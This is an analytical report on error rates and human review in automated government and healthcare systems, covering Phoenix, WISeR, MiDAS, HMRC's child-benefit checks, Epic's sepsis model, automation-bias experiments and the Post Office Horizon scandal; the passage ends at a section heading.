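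In March 2026, the Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Opportunity to address risks before launching the government’s new pay system* concluded that the project's managers were on course to deliver accurate pay and value for money. But the preliminary cost estimate exceeds C$4.2 billion, excluding some important transition costs, and the department had not decided how to measure savings. Leaving this undecided may be better than promising a fixed C$70 million a year, since nobody has yet cut posts to meet such a promise, but it also makes failure harder to recognise.

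The department again faces some of the pressure it faced with Phoenix. In January 2026 it shortened the schedule for moving everyone to Dayforce by about three years, partly to avoid the cost and complexity of running two systems for so long. The change reduces the period of parallel running, a safeguard that Phoenix lacked. The auditors warned that the shorter schedule also leaves less time to clear the backlog, whose errors could pass into the new system.

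The government is also cutting spending again. Cimellaro (2026) reported in *PBO flags impacts of government cuts on Phoenix pay system* that Canada's budget watchdog has warned Parliament about how the cuts could affect Phoenix. Job cuts can add to a pay centre's work because departures generate pay transactions.

The department's response includes an AI assistant that handles routine tasks for pay advisers. An adviser must review and approve each case, which is sensible as long as the adviser has time to do it.

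### What staff cuts do to checking

Suppose an agency has 50 reviewers who check an automated system's decisions. Each works seven hours a day, and together they receive 1,400 cases a day, so they have 15 minutes for each case. That is enough to open the file, look up a record and perhaps make a phone call. The agency then cuts the team to 15 and, because the system is fast, doubles the number of cases to 2,800 a day. The remaining reviewers have 2.25 minutes for each case.

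To continue the example with invented rates, suppose the system is wrong in 5% of cases, and reviewers catch 80% of its errors when they have 15 minutes but only 10% when they have 2.25 minutes.

| Per day | Before the cuts | After the cuts |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 50 | 15 |
| Total working minutes | 21,000 | 6,300 |
| Cases | 1,400 | 2,800 |
| Minutes per case | 15 | 2.25 |
| Wrong decisions by the system | 70 | 140 |
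| Errors that reviewers catch | 56 | 14 |
| Errors that get through | 14 | 126 |

Nine times as many errors now get through. The agency can truthfully say in both columns that a person reviews every decision. In its own records, the system also appears to have improved, because reviewers used to find errors in 4% of cases and now find them in 0.5%. A manager who reads those figures will see no reason to restore the posts and may well cut more. Michigan's agency took such cuts to their limit when it let MiDAS make fraud findings with no active human oversight.

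The cuts are easier to defend if reviewers can spend less time on easy cases, but this requires someone to reliably tell which cases are easy. If 80% of cases are easy and take one minute each, the 15 reviewers have about seven minutes for each of the others. If the system does the sorting, the cases it gets wrong with high confidence will be classed as easy.

The agency could instead use the team's 6,300 minutes to give a random 420 cases the full 15 minutes each. The reviewers would catch about 17 errors and let about 123 through, nearly the same as if they hurried through all 2,800 cases. But they would find errors in about 4% of the cases they checked, close to the true 5%, so the agency would at least know that it had a problem. Sampling would not help the people whose cases went unchecked. To give every case 15 minutes again, the agency would need 100 reviewers, 85 more than it has,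 and would have to train the new ones.

### "We just don't have the resources anymore"

Officials seldom admit in public that they can't provide human checks, but one did in October 2026. Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, called the human in the loop "untenable" and said the department lacked the resources and contract support for it, Will reported. Rojas wanted AI tools to "do the work, and then report back to us". He based his argument on the shortage of people, not on evidence that the tools make few mistakes.

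Rojas proposed substitutes. He said agents should have "minimal privileges, minimal role", and should run without a person only where an agency has a good risk management framework and has analysed its networks. He also wanted a "demilitarized zone", a buffer network between internal and outside systems. Staff could monitor the tools continuously under "zero-trust" principles, in which a network trusts no user or program by default. He called for vendors to improve their products and for national rules on AI.

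These are good security measures, and they may be enough for routine IT work. Narrower permissions would probably have prevented Amazon's Kiro outage. But they limit what an agent can access, and an agent allowed only to read applications and recommend an answer can still recommend the wrong one while its network traffic looks normal. Someone also has to read what the tools report.

Ajay Phogat, a senior adviser to the chief information officer at US Customs and Border Protection, argued at the same event for keeping humans in the loop. He compared using AI to giving a child a gun, saying "you are still responsible for the consequences". Officials from other agencies put more weight on governance. The National Nuclear Security Administration, for instance, allows only certain models and monitors them continuously. Phogat is right about responsibility, but holding people responsible doesn't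 provide the staff to review the AI's work. If Rojas is right about resources, agencies should either pay for the checks or keep AI agents out of decisions that need them.

### Medicare contractors who earn a share of the savings

A US government trial called WISeR pays its reviewers directly from the savings. The reviewers are private companies that use AI to assess requests for coverage under Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older and some disabled people. Since January 2026, doctors in six states have needed prior authorisation (approval in advance) to be sure that traditional Medicare will pay for 13 kinds of service, such as steroid injections in the spine and implanted nerve stimulators.

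The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs WISeR, normally pays contractors for the cost of their reviews. WISeR companies instead receive a share of "averted expenses," according to *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), a decision by GAO, Congress's audit office. They earn money when a request does not lead to a paid claim, even if the patient needed the treatment but gave up, unless someone appeals and wins.

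Doctors can skip the request, but then the same company reviews the claim before Medicare pays it. The health department called the model voluntary, but the audit office's general counsel called doctors' participation "largely involuntary" (Medical Economics, 2026).

#### The agency's case

CMS explains its reasons for the trial in its *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*. Some providers bill for expensive procedures that don't help the patient and can cause pain, bleeding or infection. The trial covers a narrow list of services with existing coverage rules and leaves out emergencies. CMS hopes the technology will approve most sound requests quickly. AI cannot refuse a request alone, because a qualified clinician must review every denial.

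It also points to several features that make a wrong denial expensive for the company. Doctors can resubmit a request as often as they like, and the company pays for each review but earns only one payment per patient, which it loses if an appeal succeeds. CMS audits decisions, pays companies less if their quality scores are poor and can remove those that are often wrong.

These are real safeguards, and Phoenix had nothing like them, but the financial penalty is small. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, sued for the programme's records and found, in a batch it published in September 2026, that low quality scores reduce payments by only 5–10%. At that rate, a company that earned $1 million from denials would keep at least $900,000. Losing payment after an appeal is a stronger deterrent, but only for denials that somebody appeals.

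#### What the records show

CMS launched the programme six months after announcing it. About a month before the start, Innovaccer, the company responsible for Ohio, warned that its software was incomplete and not fully tested, according to the records EFF obtained. CMS did not delay. Innovaccer replied that it would approve every request until the software was ready, since "auto-affirming is the only path available". As in the Phoenix launch, the date mattered more than the tests. But Innovaccer could fall back on automatic approval, which protected patients at the expense of Medicare and the company's own earnings.

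More than 800 further pages followed on 27 October, as Cohen and Guariglia (2026) announced in *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment*. They include letters in which CMS confronted four of the six companies between January and March. Hanson (2026), in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, describes what the agency had found:

- Genzeon, in New Jersey, had 459 cases awaiting a decision letter, some of them 23 days old, against a limit of three days.
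- Zyter, in Arizona, had sent no decision letters at all to providers or patients.
- Virtix Health, in Washington state, had sent blank or incomplete letters, and its "denial patterns" raised questions about whether it was following the programme's guidance.
- Innovaccer had missed an extended deadline for opening its online portal, and CMS threatened to withhold payments.

Genzeon took full responsibility and said it had fixed most of the causes. Zyter blamed a compressed schedule and said its technical problems had not affected clinical review. The letters are also evidence that CMS was watching and acted within weeks. They concern delays and paperwork more than wrong decisions, and as Hanson notes, they don't establish that anyone lost necessary care. In feedback forms that EFF published, doctors did report harm from delay, including patients crying in pain while they waited.

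Two companies denied more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and Virtix denied more than it approved. These counts don't show whether the reviewing was bad or whether it correctly rejected many requests for services that CMS chose because doctors overuse them.

It does allow a rough check on the promise of clinical review. Reviewing 20,000 denials at 15 minutes each would have kept about 12 clinicians busy full-time for the three months. At 2.25 minutes each, two would have been enough. Either staffing level would satisfy a rule that a clinician must review every denial.

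The evidence does not show how often the denials are wrong. In June 2026, 31 House Democrats asked CMS for appeal rates, the success rate of those appeals, and the results of its first audit. They complained that the agency had not released comprehensive data, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *31 House Democrats press CMS on Medicare prior authorization pilot*. The lawmakers cited a 2018 inspector general's report on private Medicare plans, in which 75% of appealed denials were overturned. Those plans are a different programme, and people probably appeal the weakest denials, but the result is a reason to want the same figure for WISeR.

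The savings may be smaller than the design assumes. KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare’s New WISeR Model* points out that spending on skin substitutes, used to treat chronic wounds, grew largely because prices rose, and prior authorisation doesn't change prices. CMS expects a separate nationwide price reform, which doesn't require denying any requests, to cut that spending by nearly 90% in 2026.

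In June 2025, half a year before the trial had produced any evidence, CMS planners listed services they might later add to the trial, including cancer treatment and air ambulances, according to records that EFF released. Some of the services would need urgent decisions, so delays like those of early 2026 would do far more damage in those cases.

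## How the error rate goes unmeasured

The public doesn't know how often WISeR's denials are wrong, and many organisations don't know the error rates of their own systems. They launch a system without testing it, rely on the vendor's figures, drop a check that takes too long, or assume that a system with few complaints is accurate. Managers then have no bad results to suppress or explain away.

### Tests that leave no record

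The Phoenix project had kept its test results, so Canada's auditors could show that parts of the system had failed. *Data documentation for IRS’s AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* (Bracken, 2026) reports that the US Treasury's inspector general for tax administration looked for records of testing in five uses of AI at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, and found documents describing the testing for only one. Managers said that their staff had checked the data and agreed that better records would probably help them manage risk, but they had not made it a priority to write the checks down or standardise them.

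Five is a small number, and missing paperwork doesn't prove missing tests. Still, if a result exists only in a data scientist's memory, nobody can compare it with next year's, and nobody outside the team can tell how long the check took. The agency would also struggle to show that it had followed federal rules, which require testing of high-impact AI unless an official waives it. The IRS accepted the inspector's recommendations and promised to complete impact assessments for high-impact systems it had already deployed, which is too late to inform the decision to launch them.

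The same inspector had reported on IRS chatbots in July. *Are IRS Chatbots Really Helping Taxpayers?* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the agency's data on their performance is unreliable, which limits its ability to tell whether they work. The article also reports that the auditors identified 29 responses and 44 keywords or questions where a chatbot gave too little information or failed to recognise what the user had typed. Managers began to act on those counts, although they aren't an error rate.

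Job cuts make it harder to measure error rates. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that job cuts had left the IRS without enough skilled employees to support or develop AI tools, and that the agency's AI inventory was incomplete. Tools missing from the inventory are unlikely to be tested.

### Relying on the vendor's figures

An organisation that buys a system can ask the seller how accurate it is. Even an honest answer may not apply to the buyer's own use, because the seller measured accuracy on other people, in another place, and perhaps with a generous definition of success.

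Epic Systems sells electronic health-record software to American hospitals. In 2018 it released the Epic Sepsis Model, which was trained on past records to score patients' risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Early treatment of sepsis saves lives, and hundreds of hospitals adopted the model.

The best-known outside check came three years later. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), Wong, Otles and colleagues examined 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. The model raised alerts in 6,971 stays (18%), and about one in eight of those stays involved sepsis. It missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases, so its sensitivity, the share of real cases it caught, was 33%.

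Other hospitals got different results. Researchers often summarise such models by the AUC, the chance that a model scores a patient who develops sepsis higher than one who does not. Random guessing would get 0.5. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside studies of the first version found AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83, so the model was useful in some places and no better than chance in at least one. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* found that several of Epic's other prediction tools also did worse, and less consistently, in outside tests than in the company's own.

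One likely reason is that the first version used antibiotic orders as an input. Doctors order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, so a prediction could count as correct when it only repeated what the doctor suspected.

#### The second version

Epic released a new model in November 2022. Hospitals can train it on their own patients, and it uses a clinical definition of sepsis, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. The evaluation has also improved. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested both versions on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems. The new model beat the old one at every site. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, so this time the results were consistent with Epic's own figures of 0.83 to 0.86.

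They would not have told a hospital how many false alarms to expect. The researchers set the alert threshold at each site so that the model caught 60% of cases. Of the patients it flagged, 13% had sepsis at one site and 26% at another. The score needed to reach 60% ranged from 14 to 37, so a hospital that copied its neighbour's threshold could get far more alerts or catch far fewer cases than it wanted. Staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who would develop sepsis in the next 12 hours.

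The study also left out patients who met the criteria for sepsis in their first hour without a blood count, because Epic advises against using the model's scores for them. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at the University of Michigan. If they count as missed, the model caught about 42% of all cases there.

Wong and colleagues would have preferred to compare both models with alerts turned off, but the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care. An alert may prompt a doctor to order the cultures and antibiotics that the study then uses to identify sepsis, which would make the model look more accurate than it is. Sepsis rates did not change after the switch, so the effect was probably small. Testing without alerts is easiest before a hospital relies on the tool, but many health systems skip it.

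By Epic's count, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version in August 2025. More than 100 organisations were still using the old one, four years after the Michigan study.

### The employment check that HMRC dropped

A pilot is useful evidence only about the process it tested. In 2024 HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), Britain's tax authority, tried using Home Office travel records to find people who had moved abroad and kept claiming child benefit. The tool matched data and used no learned model. The National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) describes in detail what followed.

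HMRC knew the travel records were incomplete. The records showed who had booked a flight, including people who never boarded, and did not cover ferries or the Channel Tunnel. Someone who flew out of Belfast and came home through Dublin and across the land border could look like an emigrant. In the pilot, experienced staff therefore checked payroll tax records for signs that a claimant still had a job in the UK. These checks removed about an eighth of the matches before anyone lost a payment.

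HMRC opened enquiries into the remaining 3,656 claims, stopped the payments at once and asked for proof of residence. It judged 61% of the claimants ineligible. HMRC took this as support for suspending payments immediately, since its other child benefit checks found fraud or error in only about half of cases. But it also meant that 39% of the families whose payments HMRC had stopped were entitled to them.

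By the time the full rollout began in August 2025, HMRC had moved the employment check from the start of the process to the end. Ministers said in a written answer that this was to "streamline the process" (UK Parliament, 2025). HMRC told the auditors that the main reason was staffing. The experienced staff it had planned to use were not available in time, and it thought the check was too complicated for the temporary workers who replaced them. Operations, analysis and policy staff made the decision at a workshop in May 2025, without a formal risk assessment. The travel data also now covered the previous five years instead of the previous 12 months, which HMRC noticed only after the rollout had started.

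By October HMRC had suspended payments to 23,794 claimants. One family had missed its flight because a child had a seizure at the departure gate, according to The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume*. By April 2026 HMRC had confirmed 38% of the claimants as ineligible and cleared 14,156 (59%). Of those 14,156, 5,327 were cleared by a simpler version of the employment check, which HMRC brought back in late October. Most of those families would probably have kept their payments if HMRC had run the check before suspending them.

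Neither percentage reliably shows how many claimants had left the country. HMRC began letting claimants confirm their eligibility by phone without documents, which may have cleared some who had moved abroad. It also ended payments to people who didn't reply, so those counted as ineligible may include eligible parents who never opened the letter or gave up on its 70-odd questions. HMRC investigated only claimants the data match had flagged, so it learned nothing about emigrants the match had missed.

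HMRC measured ineligible claims and losses prevented, but it had no target or direct measure for what happened to eligible families. It told the National Audit Office that complaints and compensation had stayed low. By April 2026 it had paid a total of £3,200 to 51 people, about one in 280 of the claimants it had cleared. Compensation is therefore a very poor guide to how many families the scheme had wrongly cut off.

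Phone calls to HMRC about the scheme were a better signal, rising from 132 in the week of 15 September to 3,205 in the week of 27 October, while complaints about child benefit overall did not increase. HMRC responded to the calls and press coverage by stopping new enquiries at the end of October. When it restarted in March 2026, it had restored the employment check and gave people at least a month to reply before suspending payments. It opened only 50 cases a week at first, and a separate team checked how each one was handled.

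HMRC also told the auditors that it had not used automated decision-making, because a member of staff made each decision to suspend. This did little to protect the families, because staff no longer looked at the record most likely to show that the match was wrong.

### Why appeals cannot give an error rate

Appeals seem to let an agency measure accuracy with little effort, since the people affected do the checking. Suppose an agency makes 10,000 automated decisions, people appeal 200 of them, and the agency reverses 180.

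If every appeal reached the right result, the system made at least 180 errors. Nobody has examined the other 9,800 decisions, any number of which could be wrong, so the total lies anywhere between 180 and 9,980. The appeals therefore don't establish the error rate, though a critic could put it at 90% (180 of 200 appeals) and the agency at 1.8% (180 of 10,000 decisions).

To narrow that range, the agency would have to know how likely a wronged person is to appeal. If one in ten does, 180 successful appeals imply 1,800 errors, but if one in fifty does, they imply 9,000. The agency can't calculate that likelihood without knowing how many people it has wronged. It can't safely use a figure from another scheme either, because the likelihood depends on the size of the debt, the clarity of the letter, the deadline and whether the person can find a lawyer. Only a small fraction of Robodebt debts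 reached a tribunal. A fall in appeals can mean that the system has improved or that the agency has made appealing harder.

#### What a random sample adds

The agency could instead investigate 400 of the 10,000 decisions, chosen at random. If 40 are wrong, its best estimate of the error rate is 10%. The standard error, which measures how much that estimate would vary from one sample to another, is the square root of 0.1 × 0.9 ÷ 400, or 1.5 percentage points. Doubling that gives the usual 95% margin of about 3 points, so the true rate is probably between 7% and 13%, or 700 to 1,300 wrong decisions.

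Reviewing a sample of 400 decisions at 15 minutes each would take 100 hours. A sample of that size from a million decisions would have nearly the same margin of error as one from a smaller agency's caseload, so a large agency has no better excuse than a small one for not measuring its error rate.

The estimate depends on several assumptions:

- Every decision had the same chance of selection. A sample of appealed cases, or of files that happened to be easy to find, would bring back the original problem.
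- The reviewers get the right answer. If they only reread the system's own reasoning, they will repeat its mistakes.
- They can settle every case. If 40 of the 400 files lack the necessary records and 40 of the other 360 are wrong, the share of errors in the sample is somewhere between 10% and 20%, before any allowance for chance.
- The system and the people it judges stay much the same. An estimate from March may not hold after an update in June, which matters more for AI models that vendors change often than for a fixed formula.

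A sample of 400 can also miss problems in a small group. If 5% of the decisions concern people with irregular earnings, only about 20 of them will be in the sample, and a 10% error rate among those 20 would have a margin of error of roughly 13 percentage points. An agency that has reason to worry about such a group should draw a separate sample from it. Even if reviewers found no errors in the 400 cases, there could still be about 75 in the full 10,000.

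### MiDAS and 44,000 wrong findings that nobody appealed

Michigan ran something close to this experiment, though it started two years late and had to review far more than 400 cases.

#### How the system found fraud

Michigan's unemployment agency was under financial pressure when it commissioned MiDAS. *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) reports that the agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010 and that the state's auditor found it had failed to collect fraud penalties for more than three years. An agency in that position is likely to see a sharp rise in fraud findings as good news.

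MiDAS often inferred fraud from wages averaged over a whole quarter. In a made-up case, a woman earns $6,500 in the first five weeks of a 13-week quarter, loses her job and claims benefits for the other eight weeks. Averaging assigns her $500 for every week, so she appears to have worked while claiming and hidden her pay. The US Department of Labor has since disallowed this practice, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency. Robodebt later made the same mistake with a year's earnings. Neither calculation involved machine learning.

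Government Technology reported that the period without human oversight ran from 1 October 2013 to 7 August 2015, and that some cases dated from as early as 2007. Someone accused over a claim that old would need pay records from a job she might have left six years earlier.

#### Notice and penalties

State auditors found that in 2014 the agency did not properly notify the people it accused, so they could not appeal in time (Open Minds, *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud*, 2017). The auditors also said that the agency needed to better explain why it was accusing people (FOX 17, 2016).

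The penalty for fraud was 400%, according to Steve Gray, a lawyer who represented some of the accused, in WDET's *Hundreds Still Awaiting Vindication After Being Accused of Unemployment Fraud* (2017). On $2,000 of disputed benefits, the penalty would be $8,000. WDET also reports that some people never received the notice and took more than a year to find out what had happened, and that the agency then contested their requests to reopen the case. Carr describes garnished wages, repossessed cars, lost homes and bankruptcies.

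#### What the state found when it looked

Michigan later re-examined its findings, first those the computer had made alone and then those in which staff had played some part.

| Fraud findings reviewed | Number reviewed | Number reversed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer alone, first review | 22,427 | 20,965 | 93% |
| Some staff involvement, by May 2017 | 14,454 | 6,872 | 47.5% |
| Penalised and never appealed, final review | 62,784 | about 44,000 | 70% |

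The figures for the first review come from Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017). The Associated Press (2017) reported that those cases were the ones "handled solely by computer", and put the figure for cases with some staff involvement at 44%, slightly lower than the agency's. MIRS News Service's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned* (2017) reports that the final review covered 49,910 people and included any case in which the computer had played a part.

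The lower rate where staff were involved suggests that they caught some errors, but the two groups may have contained different kinds of cases. Even with staff involved, nearly half of the findings were wrong or unsupported.

A reversal does not always mean the claimant was innocent. Wage averaging accounted for 72% of the reversals among the partly reviewed cases. Reviewers reversed those findings unless the employer supplied a week-by-week breakdown of pay, and the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency said employers often didn't cooperate. Some people who had hidden earnings probably had their findings reversed as a result. But the agency had accused and fined all of these claimants without that breakdown, so the reversal rate is a fair measure of findings the agency could not support.

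Before the final review, the best public indication of the error rate came from appeals. A state audit in February 2016 found that only 8% of appeals had ended with the fraud finding upheld, which Open Minds reported as a 92% error rate. That figure was too high for people who did not appeal, but the state still reversed 70% of their cases, about 44,000 by the count in WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017). The lack of an appeal therefore did not mean that a finding was sound. State officials also gave a figure of 85% for "the original fraud filings", which may have a different denominator.

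A small sample is enough to expose a system this unreliable. If the agency had pulled 20 of the computer's fraud findings at random in late 2013 and asked the employers for weekly pay records, it could have expected about 19 of the findings to prove wrong.

#### The lawsuits

When the accused challenged their cases, their lawyers found that neither the agency nor the state could produce evidence for the fraud claims, according to Carr. The agency stopped making automatic findings in August 2015. When it settled a federal lawsuit in February 2017, it formally committed to the practices it had adopted since August 2015, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017). After the final review, it refunded about $20.8 million.

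The refunds returned money the state had wrongly taken but did not cover the damage that followed. A class action, *Bauserman v. Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency*, sought compensation for that damage. Michigan's Court of Claims approved a $20 million settlement in January 2024, nearly nine years after the case began. The settlement averages roughly $6,700 for each of about 3,000 people, before any legal fees. According to Carr, MiDAS wrongly accused about 40,000 people.

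## Why officials and courts believe the computer

Michigan's agency accused people of fraud without first getting the pay records that could have settled the matter. In other cases, officials had contrary evidence and still accepted the computer's output. Sometimes the cause is what psychologists call automation bias, a person's tendency to follow an automated output, or to miss what it fails to flag, despite contrary information. An institution may also have a rule or policy of treating the output as correct. Training might reduce automation bias, but it does little where such a rule applies, because an official who doubts the computer still has to act as if it were right.

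### Experiments on automation bias

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports the founding experiment on automation bias. Eighty students each flew eight short simulated flights, using a joystick to keep a circle on a moving target while they watched a set of gauges and a map. They also had to press a button at each of 100 events, when a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marker. Half the students also had an automated aid that announced events and recommended what to do. The researchers told this group that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and the map were always right.

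The aid failed to announce six events and gave wrong instructions on six others. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, gives the average results.

| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Events missed, of the 6 the aid did not announce | 2.44 (41%) | 0.18 (3%) |
| Wrong instructions followed, of 6 | 3.92 (65%) | not applicable |
| Correct responses to the 88 events the aid handled properly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
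| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students followed nearly two-thirds of the aid's wrong instructions while the correct reading was on the same screen. On average, they guessed that about 82% of its instructions were right, when the true figure was 94%. Those who made more errors were more likely to say that the aid let them offload responsibility for watching the gauges and the map.

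The aid still improved the overall score. Students using it gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events it handled properly and about 6 fewer on the 12 it got wrong. At those rates, it would have stopped helping once it was wrong on about one event in five, provided the students kept trusting it as much. This calculation treats all errors as equally bad, which is reasonable for a simulator task but not for fraud accusations.

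Professionals made the same kind of mistake. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) describes simulated flights in which the cockpit display showed a false engine fire message. The researchers had reminded the pilots of five other signs of an engine fire that they could check, but virtually all of the pilots shut down the engine. In a questionnaire afterwards, they said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

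Adding a second person may not help either. In another of Skitka's experiments, 48 students worked alone and 48 pairs shared the job of watching for events, and the pairs made about as many errors as the students working alone. The second student in each pair also had multiplication problems to do, so an undistracted partner might have caught more, but a second reviewer in a busy office usually has other work too.

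#### Pathologists and an AI's estimate

A more recent experiment found a smaller effect among experts. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. The experts first worked alone, then repeated the task two weeks later with an AI's estimate in view.

The AI made them more accurate overall, but it also led some experts to change correct answers to wrong ones, at a rate of about 7%. That is far below the students' 65%, but it counts only cases in which the expert had already reached a correct answer without help. Time pressure did not make these reversals more common, though it made the resulting errors larger. Experts with more experience relied on the AI less.

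Researchers often measure the pull of a suggestion by its weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

If an expert first estimates 40%, sees the AI estimate 60% and settles on 50%, the expert has moved 10 of the 20 points toward the AI's estimate, which gives the advice a weight of 0.5. Rosbach and colleagues used a statistical model instead of this ratio and found that the AI's estimate influenced the final answer nearly as much as the expert's own first estimate.

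This anchoring effect, as they call it, isn't obviously a mistake, though they treat it as a bias. If a second opinion is independent and about as good as your own, averaging the two is sensible, and they note that a weight of about one half would generally be rational. The harm comes from giving a bad estimate the same weight as a good one. An expert can avoid that only by knowing where the AI tends to fail, which requires error rates for different kinds of case.

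#### Language models that check other tools

An organisation short of reviewers may be tempted to have a second AI check the first. Software teams already do something similar when they use a language model to judge the output of a static analyser, a program that looks for faults in code without running it. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, tested whether the models are sceptical enough for this job.

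In one study, models from four vendors received pieces of C and C++ code along with notes from an analyser, some of which were falsified. The falsified notes were either false assurances that a missing safety check was present or false alarms that an existing check was missing. Across 16,572 audits, false assurances reduced the detection of real vulnerabilities by up to 19 percentage points, compared with true notes about the same operations. False alarms never significantly reduced accuracy, because the models tended to look for the supposedly missing check and find it. Telling the models to treat the notes with caution did not reliably help.

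The models had access to the code throughout, just as the students could see the gauges. The study did not test other kinds of work. If the same pattern holds there, an AI reviewer in a benefits office would query some false accusations but rarely question cases that the first system had wrongly cleared, which are also the errors that produce no complaints.

#### Civil servants who did not defer

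Some researchers have looked for automation bias in government decisions and not found it. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2022), Alon-Barkat and Busuioc ran three experiments in the Netherlands. They gave participants a prediction and said it came from either an algorithm or a human expert. Participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert. In one experiment, they followed advice more readily when it matched a stereotype about a group, whether it came from a person or a computer. The last experiment, which used civil servants shortly after the childcare benefits affair had become a national scandal, did not find this effect. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the affair had made officials more alert to discrimination by algorithms.

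These findings conflict less with the flight experiment than they appear to, because the two sets of studies made different comparisons. Skitka and colleagues compared people who had an automated aid with people who had no adviser, while the Dutch experiments compared a computer adviser with a human one. An official who defers to any confident adviser will also defer to a computer, and it doesn't help the claimant that the official would have deferred to a human expert just as readily. The Dutch results do count against the idea that every automated system triggers a special faith in machines among officials.

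### How Horizon's errors became debts and convictions

Automation bias can't fully explain the Post Office scandal, because some of the people involved knew that the computer could be wrong. The Post Office began installing Horizon, an ordinary accounting program, around September 1999, and every branch used it by early 2002. Postmasters, who run branches under contract, used it to record transactions and work out how much cash their branch should have.

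A software bug could make money seem to be missing. In a made-up example, a branch opens with £10,000 in cash, takes in £4,000 and pays out £3,000, so it should end the day with £11,000. But the software records a £2,000 deposit twice and calculates that the branch should have £13,000. The postmaster counts her cash correctly, finds £11,000, and sees a £2,000 shortfall on the screen. The screen would look the same if she had taken in £6,000 and pocketed £2,000 of it. To tell the two cases apart, someone has to examine how the software calculated the £13,000.

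The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry found that the original Horizon and the version that replaced it in 2010 both produced "illusory" losses from time to time. Some Fujitsu employees knew this before the roll-out, and a number of Post Office employees, some of them senior, knew or should have known it. Postmasters began complaining almost as soon as they had the system and continued for as long as the two versions were in use. Yet the Post Office, in the inquiry's words, "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate".

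#### Who paid for a shortfall

The Post Office used Horizon's figures to hold postmasters liable under their contracts for apparent losses. Each time, it asserted that the loss was real and the data wholly reliable. It held many thousands of people responsible for money that had never gone missing.

This arrangement also removed a reason to look for bugs. A company that bears its own losses will investigate when its accounts keep coming up short. But the Post Office could recover the money from the postmaster, so a false shortfall cost it little and could bring in cash. The postmaster had the strongest reason to find the fault but had no way to look inside the software.

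#### Prosecutions

From 2000 until the autumn of 2013, the Post Office itself prosecuted postmasters and branch staff in England and Wales. It used Horizon data as evidence that money was missing, and argued that only theft, fraud or false accounting could explain the loss. In Scotland and Northern Ireland, public prosecutors brought similar cases, and continued for some years after 2013. The inquiry found that courts had wrongly convicted many hundreds of people.

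One of them was Seema Misra. Lord Arbuthnot, a Conservative peer who has long campaigned for the postmasters, told the House of Lords that a judge sent her to prison on her son's tenth birthday, when she was eight weeks pregnant. Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes parliamentary debates, includes his speech in *All 1 Lord Arbuthnot of Edrom contributions to the Victims and Courts* (2026). Arbuthnot also said that Fujitsu had an office that altered postmasters' balances as well as correcting the program. If outsiders could change a branch's accounts, a shortfall was even weaker evidence against the postmaster.

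#### The judgments and the inquiry

About 555 claimants took the Post Office to court together. In 2019, when Horizon had been in use for about 20 years, the judge, Mr Justice Fraser, gave two main judgments, one on the contracts and one on Horizon's reliability. He accepted the claimants' main contentions "without reservation", according to the inquiry. Lord Beamish, a Labour peer and campaigner, told the Lords that the Post Office had spent more than £100 million of public money defending its position.

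After the inquiry's first volume came out in July 2025, the Post Office's chair, Railton, admitted in a statement, *We apologise unreservedly*, that the Post Office "did not listen to postmasters".

That first volume is mostly about the harm to victims and their compensation, so it gives only brief findings on who knew what. The detail should come in five further volumes, which the inquiry's chair, Sir Wyn Williams, will publish together. In July, Williams (2026) wrote in *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams* that he was still "some months away" from finishing. The people and organisations he intends to criticise can respond first, and he may change or drop criticisms as a result. In mid-November, the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's website still listed only the first volume.

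Branches still use a 2017 version of Horizon. Williams began the hearings assuming that it was more robust than earlier versions. In the first volume he wrote that this assumption may no longer be wholly justified, given evidence from Fujitsu and postmasters.

Similar disputes continue over Capture, a floppy-disk program that some branches used before Horizon. The government has agreed to compensate people harmed by Capture. But according to Parallel Parliament, Beamish told the Lords in March 2026 that the Post Office opposed the appeal when the first Capture conviction went to the Court of Appeal.

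### The presumption of computer reliability

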